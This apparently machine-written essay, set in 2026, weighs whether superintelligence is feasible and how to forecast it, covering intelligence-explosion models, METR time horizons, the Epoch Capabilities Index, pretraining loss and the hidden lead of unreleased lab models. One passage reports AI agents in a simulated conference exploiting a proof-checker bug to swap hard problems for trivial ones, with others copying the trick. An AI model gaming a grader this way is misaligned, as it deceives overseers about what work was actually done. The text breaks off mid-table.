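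Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses an economic model that shows what the two sides disagree about. Let A be the efficiency of AI researchers, meaning how much research labour they supply per unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power they have. Then

rate of increase of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

where δ is a constant. The number λ, at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way, so that doubling their number less than doubles their output. The number β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With C fixed, percentage growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Take λ as 0.7. If β is 0.5, every doubling of A raises the percentage growth rate by about 15%. If β is 0.9, every doubling lowers it by about 13%. These values are invented, but they show why Thorstad's evidence cannot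 settle the matter alone. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and only one of them is an explosion.

When λ is larger than β, A reaches infinity in the formula by a particular date. Ord shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous, when an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can help. If that cycle has a minimum length, A never reaches infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Even so, if each cycle took three months and doubled A, A would rise about a trillionfold in ten years. Ord also points out that the model describes an explosion of labour, since A measures how much work AI researchers do, not how clever they are. To get from there to superintelligence, we again need premise 4 of the earlier argument.

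Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess and Go, for example, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in Elo rating. But every 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Without an agreed scale for intelligence, neither side can say which description is right.

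Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will undergo sustained, accelerating growth that carries it several orders of magnitude past human level. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he says diminishing productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. His objections mainly weaken the words "soon after" in premise 3, because they make a rapid transition less likely but leave a slow one possible.

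### Claimed barriers

**Learning may be intractable.** *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-level AI is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no real computer could finish it. If that were right, the argument from the brain would fail at premise 2, at least for AI that learns from data.

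The proof assumes a learner that receives examples of situations and of what people did in them. The learner has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that chooses suitable behaviour in new situations noticeably more often than random guessing would. This standard is very low, which makes the result look strong. The proof then shows that such a learner could also solve a puzzle already known to be intractable. The puzzle consists of inputs with yes-or-no answers, where either some short program predicts every answer or no short program does appreciably better than random guessing. The solver must say which is the case. A learner that could find the pattern in any data could do this by looking for a pattern in the puzzle's data, so no practical learner of that kind can exist.

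Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the proof's mistake to the phrase "any data". A human-level AI has to learn human behaviour, which is highly structured (people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance). But the learner in the proof has to cope with any data that a computer could efficiently generate, including answers scrambled by a cryptographic function. The same reasoning would prove that computers can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which they had learned to do by 2012.

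The proof therefore shows that no practical method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. Nobody has proved that human behaviour *is* learnable either, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it is. A repaired proof would rule out learning to behave like people from examples of what people do, but not emulating a brain or building a system such as AlphaGo Zero that learns by playing against itself.

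**Chaotic systems limit what a superintelligence could do, but they don't rule one out.** In the weather and many other systems, tiny measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. If errors in some system doubled every two days, measuring it a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, and a further thousandfold improvement would add only another 20. Greater intelligence can't remove this limit, but people face it too, and a superintelligence has to be better than people, not perfect. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues note that no computer will search chess completely enough to play provably perfect moves, yet computers have long played far better than any human.

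**Experiments take time.** A five-year drug trial takes five years, however clever the people or machines running it. Cells take time to grow, chemicals to react and factories to build, and simulations are often too imprecise to replace real experiments. An AI could choose better experiments so that it needed fewer, or run many at once, but it would still have to wait for the results.

This limits speed, which matters because Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires results in perhaps a tenth of the time a huge team of experts would take. An AI might meet that requirement in mathematics but not in medicine, where most of the time is spent waiting. If enough fields are like medicine, no AI could meet the speed requirement, though an AI could still meet a definition based on the quality of the work. The time experiments take also limits self-improvement that depends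 on new chips or factories.

The speed of light and the minimum energy needed for computation also limit intelligence. Chalmers sees little reason to think the human brain is near these limits, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had recently reached the highest intelligence that physics allows.

### Whether present methods are enough

Whether today's methods will lead to superintelligence is a separate question. Genewein and colleagues say there is relatively broad agreement that pretraining followed by reinforcement learning is not enough for AGI, even when the model gets extra time to reason before it answers. The missing abilities include learning continually after training and making robust decisions in changing situations. Researchers may be able to add these to existing models, as they added reinforcement learning, or they may need a different approach.

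Some theoretical arguments suggest that superintelligence is feasible. Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every world that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, rules out those that conflict with what it observes, and plans its actions accordingly. AIXI achieves the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's later measure of intelligence, but no computer can run it. On one view, a language model trained to predict vast amounts of varied text roughly approximates the part of AIXI that makes predictions, and planning and reinforcement learning would supply the rest. Genewein and colleagues call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The arguments show that the present approach heads towards a known ideal, but not how near a real computer can get to it.

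The paper describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all happen at once. The first is more computing power, more data and larger models. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these multiply to roughly tenfold a year, but it is unclear how much more capable that makes AI. The second is a new kind of AI, which nobody can forecast from past trends. The third is a large group of AIs that achieves more than its members could separately, as in premise 4. The fourth is recursive self-improvement.

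Self-improvement could take three forms. AIs could write better code and designs for their successors, produce knowledge and training data that later AIs learn from, or divide up work efficiently enough to free resources for more AIs. Only the first closely resembles what Good had in mind.

Seven obstacles could slow or stop progress along these routes:

| Obstacle | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
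| Good training data runs out | Data from simulations, self-play and the AI's own best work |
| Money, chips and energy run short | Income from AI, and more efficient AI |
| Neural networks of the present kind prove inadequate | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| AI cannot form new concepts of its own | Learning directly from the physical world, or greater numbers |
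| Nobody can grade superhuman work | AI that helps to write and mark the tests |
| Governments or the public slow AI down | Economic and military competition |

Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much each of these matters. Several of the remedies also work only if AI is already good enough to help, so they would be least available if progress stopped early.

Grading deserves particular attention because reinforcement learning depends on it. In one case study, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. If graders fail this way in mathematics, where checking is relatively easy, they may do worse at judging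 a superhuman economic policy.

### The evidence from mathematics in 2026

Mathematics offers an unusually clear test of earlier scepticism about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) argued that AI would not radically change how hard it is to settle open questions. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from the usual axioms. They examined three open questions that computers had helped to settle, and said that all three were settled by brute-force search and concerned logically simple statements, roughly those that a single finite example can establish. Their examples of substantial open questions included the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

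Two years later, AI had helped to settle both. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and an OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Genewein and colleagues also list, among other results, a machine-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up calculation.

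The theorem that Dean and Naibo started from is still true, but it concerns all possible statements, and mathematicians care about a tiny, unusual selection of them. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument has the same gap, because a problem can be impossible in general but manageable in the cases that matter. Dean and Naibo's description of what AI achieves is also badly out of date. The Riemann hypothesis is about infinitely many numbers, so nobody could prove it by finding one example or checking cases one at a time.

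These results are strong evidence that language models trained with reinforcement learning can do some of the hardest intellectual work. They also support premise 4, at least in mathematics, since about 10,000 AI agents working together found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science.

Their implications for other fields are less clear. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, and people had already stated the problems and invented the concepts. Hassabis has proposed a harder test, which is whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. Genewein and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on science from before Newton would not arrive at the theory, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. Proving an old conjecture, however hard, is a different kind of discovery.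 The results also don't refute LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end, because it concerns the full range of human abilities, including practical ones such as driving. But they do remove one argument for that conclusion, namely that language models can't do original mathematics.

### Why "feasible" says little about when

The public knows about as much as the laboratories do about whether superintelligence is possible in principle, because the evidence comes from published work in physics, neuroscience and the theory of computation. That evidence strongly favors the view that superintelligence is possible. Premise 4 is the main point open to disagreement.

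Outsiders are worse placed to judge present methods because they see the proofs that succeeded, but seldom the failed attempts, the full costs or the methods still in development. A laboratory would have good reason to be more confident than the public if it had privately solved continual learning, and less confident if its largest training runs had disappointed. Even complete access might not settle the matter, because nobody has yet observed what happens when AI does most of the work of improving AI.

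Past predictions have been right about what computers could do but wrong or vague about when. Dean and Naibo quote the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did not beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1992 another researcher, Quaife, wrote that the Riemann hypothesis would one day be "fair game" for automated reasoning. That was also right, but it gave no date, so it would have been just as right if the proof had come in 2005 or 2090.

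For example, a hypothetical forecaster gives a 5% chance that superintelligence is impossible, a 50% chance that present methods are enough, and a 45% chance that it needs some new method. She thinks it has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 if present methods are enough, and a 10% chance if it needs a new method. Her overall probability that it arrives by then is 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.10, or 34.5%.

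Suppose a philosopher convinces her that superintelligence is certainly possible. She moves the 5% to the case where it needs a new method, and her probability rises by half a percentage point, to 35%. Suppose instead that new experiments convince her that present methods have an 80% chance of being enough, which leaves 15% for a new method. Her probability then rises much more, by 15 percentage points, to 49.5%.

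## Measuring the public frontier

Outsiders can test any AI model that a company releases, so the public frontier is the part of the estimate with the most data. Most arguments about how fast public models are improving rely on three measures: the length of the tasks a model can complete, its combined score on many benchmarks, and how well it predicts text.

### How long a task a model can do

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. To calculate it, METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 of these tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.

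METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no usable times for a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an h of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model METR had measured by March 2026. If β is 0.6, a value chosen here for illustration, a model with that horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes and 20% of the time on tasks of 120 hours.

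METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, and that the AI usually finishes several times faster. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time an AI can work alone. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new recruit could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would probably be quicker.

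A task's length is also only a rough guide to its difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by factors of a hundred or more.

The chart became famous because it showed such steady growth. The length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

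### How METR ran out of tasks

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires tasks that the model often fails. It had very few such tasks for Opus 4.6. The model passed more than 80% of METR's tasks, and none of them was longer than 30 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR staff member, points out that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% upper bound of 60 hours.

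Because there were so few failures, the estimate depended heavily on the shape of the curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which pushed the 50% point further out. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to just over seven hours, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them. METR's analysis also implies that about one in five of its researchers' estimates of task length is wrong by more than a factor of four.

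Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, exceeded the range that the tasks can measure reliably. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of the model to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model passed every task on every attempt, the best-fitting value of h would be infinite. The tasks can show that a model is beyond 16 hours, but they can't distinguish 20 hours from 200.

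METR published results from a harder set of tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The set included tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

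Data from real workplaces give a similar impression. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and concludes that AI completes much shorter tasks in that work. The horizon at 80% success on real work at OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. These figures may understate what the models can do, since employees have little reason to give AI a task they expect it to fail. But they suggest that a 16-hour horizon on tidy, automatically marked tasks is worth much less than 16 hours of an employee's work.

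### Why a passed test says so little

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. This can happen quickly. When the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics questions, in November 2024, the available models scored 2%. A month later, OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2% (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*).

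If a high jumper clears 1.80 metres and repeatedly fails at 1.90, we know fairly well how high they can jump. But if the stand only goes up to 1.80 and they clear it every time, we know only that they can jump at least that high. Similarly, a benchmark puts an upper bound on a model's ability only if the model fails some of its tasks.

As models pass more tests, it becomes harder to argue that superintelligence is far away, because much of the best evidence for that came from tests that models failed. Anthropic had used such tests to show that its earlier models could not do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 got top marks on them, so Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could replace such a colleague, and they said no (*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*). They may well have been right, but outsiders have less reason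 to trust a company's survey of its own staff than a test they could repeat.

A model's failure on a task shows a limit of its ability only if the testers gave it suitable tools and enough time. Before the main test, METR adjusts the software around each model using a small, separate set of tasks. It also checks successful attempts for cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

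Writing harder tests is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. If METR wanted two people to do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, it would need 3,200 hours of specialist work. The essay puts the cost at well over a million dollars, not counting the cost of developing the tasks. Models might also saturate the new tests before the tests were ready. The essay predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities.

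Another remedy is a task with no pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human experts achieve the same improvement for the same money. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 of human work. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving an already fast record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Models can keep improving on such a test until the training time reaches some physical minimum, so it should stay informative for longer than a test with a pass mark. However, it covers one narrow problem, and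 stronger models have appeared since.

### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. When models saturate an old benchmark, Epoch AI can still use newer, harder ones to measure progress.

The method is called item response theory, and examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, on the same scale, and predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

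score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, notes that not every model has to take every test. Two models can get comparable scores without having taken any test in common, provided that other models link their tests.

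Here is an invented example with two benchmarks, one of difficulty 120 and one of difficulty 160, where a is 0.1 for both:

| Model's ability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |
| 170 | 99% | 73% |

Going from 160 to 170 on the index adds about one percentage point on the easy benchmark, and a few wrongly marked answers could hide that gain. The same increase adds 23 points on the hard benchmark. The index therefore works only while people keep making benchmarks that the best models have not saturated.

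Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous best of 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record later that month. Epoch AI estimates that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Anthropic calculates its own version, often called the AECI. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos #3* that its numbers differ from the public ones because it includes private benchmarks. *Over eight months of progress in two* includes Anthropic's estimate that its best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, which is very close to Epoch's trend. Mythos Preview then scored above that line, but the later Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. The answer to whether progress has sped up may therefore depend on which models are counted, and including unreleased models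 changes it again.

The index also inherits the biases of the benchmarks in it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. It also tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

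Reading the index as a measure of distance has a deeper problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. In the invented example, ten extra points multiply a model's odds of answering a question correctly by about 2.7, wherever it starts. But a rise from 140 to 150 might make a model slightly better at routine programming, while a rise from 170 to 180 lets it do original research, or the larger gain might come from the first rise. If Lewis is right, scores can show reasonably well which of two models is better, but not by how much.

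### How well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed pretraining loss as a measure that needs no test questions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A lower loss means the model predicts unseen text better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, and log-perplexity is the loss itself.

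The table also shows the loss as the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms).

| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | 45% or more | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
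| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

These changes are very small for such large differences in what the models can do. Pachocki explains this by saying that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training mostly brings them out. His main example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that answers to long-standing questions then began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread.

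Pachocki expects more new abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI doesn't know what they will be, and he says it may not be testing for them. It also wasn't clear in advance that the earlier abilities would appear where they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This seriously limits forecasting, because even with a perfect prediction of next year's loss, forecasters wouldn't know what a model with that loss could do.

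OpenAI measures the loss on its own private code. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* reports, from a conversation about that model, that the company uses this code because it knows the code was never public, so the model cannot have memorised it. Pachocki accepts that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

He also concedes four weaknesses. One is that companies train on different data and test on different text, which makes their losses hard to compare. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised the same objection. This weakness looks fixable, since Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an independent body could fairly easily put together a single set of test text for all companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, AI Futures Project, 2026).

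The loss also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and it doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. For example, a model becomes far more capable when it reasons step by step before answering, but its loss stays the same.

Finally, nobody knows how low the loss can go, because some of what people write is unpredictable and we don't know how much. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would cover half of the remaining distance if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. Mint's *Explained* reproduces a passage in which Pachocki expects the curve to appear to slow down near the lowest possible loss, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. A flattening curve could therefore mean that progress is slowing or that it is as fast as ever.

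### Is the curve real?

The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining, and that pretraining has since started improving again. OpenAI attributes the recent fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

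Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small. OpenAI also used a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the published figures may not allow for the change.

A change of tokenizer could matter because the loss is averaged per token. In an invented example, the old tokenizer cuts a passage into 1,000 tokens, and a model with an average loss of 0.90 has a total loss of 900. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts it exactly as well still has a total loss of 900, but its average is now 1.00, which looks worse. Such a switch could hide real progress and make part of the curve look flatter than it should. OpenAI could settle the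 question by publishing the loss per character, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer cuts the text.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the loss curve for successive Claude models. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that pretraining loss misses too much of what makes models capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI's models show the same pattern even more clearly:

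| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI score rose by 22 points, more than a year and a half of progress at the usual rate. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores well below o3. A rule that limited models by their loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

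Kaplan also thinks companies will find it easy to manipulate the loss once they have a reason to. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to every token containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a Superhuman AI Researcher.

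Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using the loss on its own, but they don't refute Pachocki's main claim that better pretraining gives later training more to work with. That claim can be true even if later training made most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. A falling loss is a reason to expect new abilities, but abilities can also improve while the loss is flat, as they did in the three years after GPT-4.

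### No mark for superintelligence

On all three measures AI is improving quickly, but nobody can point to the place on any of them where superintelligence begins. Suppose that the ECI will keep rising from 174 by exactly 14 points a year. The date then depends entirely on which score we take to mean superintelligence. The three thresholds here are invented:

| Threshold | Points still to go | Years at 14 points a year | Years at 28 points a year |
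|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | 14 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 216 | 42 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 126 | 9 | 4.5 |

Doubling the speed of progress halves the wait, while moving the threshold from 188 to 300 makes the wait nine times as long. No published evidence favours one of these thresholds over the others. People argue far more about whether the speed of progress has changed than about the threshold, although the threshold makes the bigger difference here.

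Testing human experts on the benchmarks would help a little, because it would show where people fall on the scale. It still wouldn't show how far above them an AI must score to count as superintelligent. Thermometer makers could mark the freezing point by putting the instrument in melting ice, but nobody has a superintelligence whose score could mark that threshold.

The time horizon has a further difficulty, because it is measured in human working time. A horizon of 16 hours that doubles every four months would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 28 months, and a 40-year career in a little over four years. It isn't clear what a career-long task would be, though. METR counts only coherent work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. The tasks that would best distinguish a superintelligence from a very good expert are those no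 human can do, and they can't be placed on the scale because they have no human completion time.

### Unsolved problems as a test

Unsolved problems avoid some of these difficulties. The examiner doesn't need to know the answer, so the test can go beyond human ability, and there is no existing solution to leak into the training data. In mathematics, a computer can also check the result. Readers of *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggested the open-problems part of FrontierMath and a project called First Proof, which gathers real open problems and gives them to AI systems.

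The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous success of this kind. It was originally 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to reduce it to 76,000 lines. This reduction reveals far more about the model than any saturated benchmark could.

Each problem can test models fairly only once, however, because later models may have learned the published solution in training. A fair comparison therefore has to give the same new problems to several models at the same time. Fixing the list in advance also helps. If a company announces only the problems its models solved, outsiders can't tell whether it tried 20 or 20,000.

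Counting the unsolved problems a model has solved also gives little warning of progress. A model can score close to zero for a long time and then solve many at once, much as OpenAI's models did when the loss reached about 0.76. We can't be sure how hard a problem is until somebody solves it, and some may have stayed open mainly because few people tried.

The biggest gap is in what these problems cover. One reader of the essay argued that proving theorems, like playing chess or Go, is an intuitive search through possibilities that follow fairly simple rules, and that computers could master all three while human-level AI was still far off. The proofs of 2026 are much harder to dismiss than a chess victory, but most work still has no proof checker. Nobody can verify a new school curriculum or a choice of research programme in an afternoon, and some take years to assess.

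Another suggestion was to test AI on real jobs that need doing anyway. METR's request for new evaluations was a test of this kind, because its staff could have used any good ones. Expert judges can set such a test without knowing the best answer, and at present it clearly shows something that models do badly. But the judges must be able to recognise good work. If a model designed an evaluation too subtle for METR's staff to understand, they might well mark it as useless.

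## Estimating what the laboratories have not released

A laboratory usually has a model weeks or months before the public can use it, and it never releases some models. Public models show how good AI was a while ago. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the hidden lead, which is how far a laboratory's best internal model is ahead of the best model the public can use. That public model may come from another company, so a laboratory that is slow to release models doesn't necessarily have a large hidden lead.

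### How AI research became secret

Until about 2019 the leading AI laboratories published most of what they discovered. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and described it in a paper, so anyone could copy the design. OpenAI promised to publish its work when it began in 2015, but warned in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published.

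In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model, for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation cheaply, and released it nine months later. In 2020 it published the size of GPT-3 and a description of the training data, but customers could only use the model through OpenAI's servers. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size, design, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. In 2024 it hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind would hold back its most strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

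Security became a stronger reason for secrecy as models became more valuable to steal. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned how its researchers design their models. The article adds that a company whose AI speeds up research may now prefer not to sell it, because competitors would use it to catch up.

Laboratories rarely publish their failed experiments either, so secrecy can hide bad news as well as good.

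In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining losses of their models, including unreleased ones. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets. OpenAI accepted that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. Kaplan called such data rare and valuable in Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

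### Models that stayed inside

OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. GPT-5, released the next month, was a different model, and AI Frontiers noted that the olympiad model would stay internal for months. The olympiad result doesn't show how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of public ones in general, because a model that excels at contest problems may be no better than public models at other work.

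The dates are clearer for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*. The model was too good at hacking for a general release, so in April the company gave it to selected organisations to help them fix flaws in their software. In June Anthropic launched a similar model, Claude Fable 5, for general use. The delay was less than two and a half months for the selected organisations and about three and a half for everyone else. The AI Futures Project counted only Mythos, and put the delay at four months so far.

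Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes the remark.

Unreleased models also produced some of the famous mathematics of 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with a "research" version of Claude that the public could not use, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

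Anthropic's own charts give the most direct view so far of how far a laboratory's unreleased models are ahead of its released ones. They show three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, none of which Anthropic had released by 5 December. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Fable 5.2 had come out only that month. OpenAI's curve also ends with an unreleased model from November, and Mowshowitz points out that this model predicts text noticeably better than GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model.

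### Turning months into points

A forecaster who knows how fast AI is improving can convert a lead in months into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best public score has been rising by about 14 points a year. The last column of the table assumes progress inside the laboratory is twice as fast, roughly the speed-up METR found at Anthropic.

| Hidden lead | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
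|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| 6 months | 7 points | 14 points |
| 12 months | 14 points | 28 points |

The best public model scored 174 in November 2026. If the best internal model was six months ahead, it would have scored about 181 at the ordinary pace of progress and 188 at twice that pace.

A lead that stays the same in months can therefore grow in ability. Suppose that one company makes all the best models and always releases them six months after finishing them. Its internal models have been improving by 14 points a year, and on 1 January the pace doubles:

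| Date | Best internal model | Best public model | Hidden lead |
|---|---|---|---|
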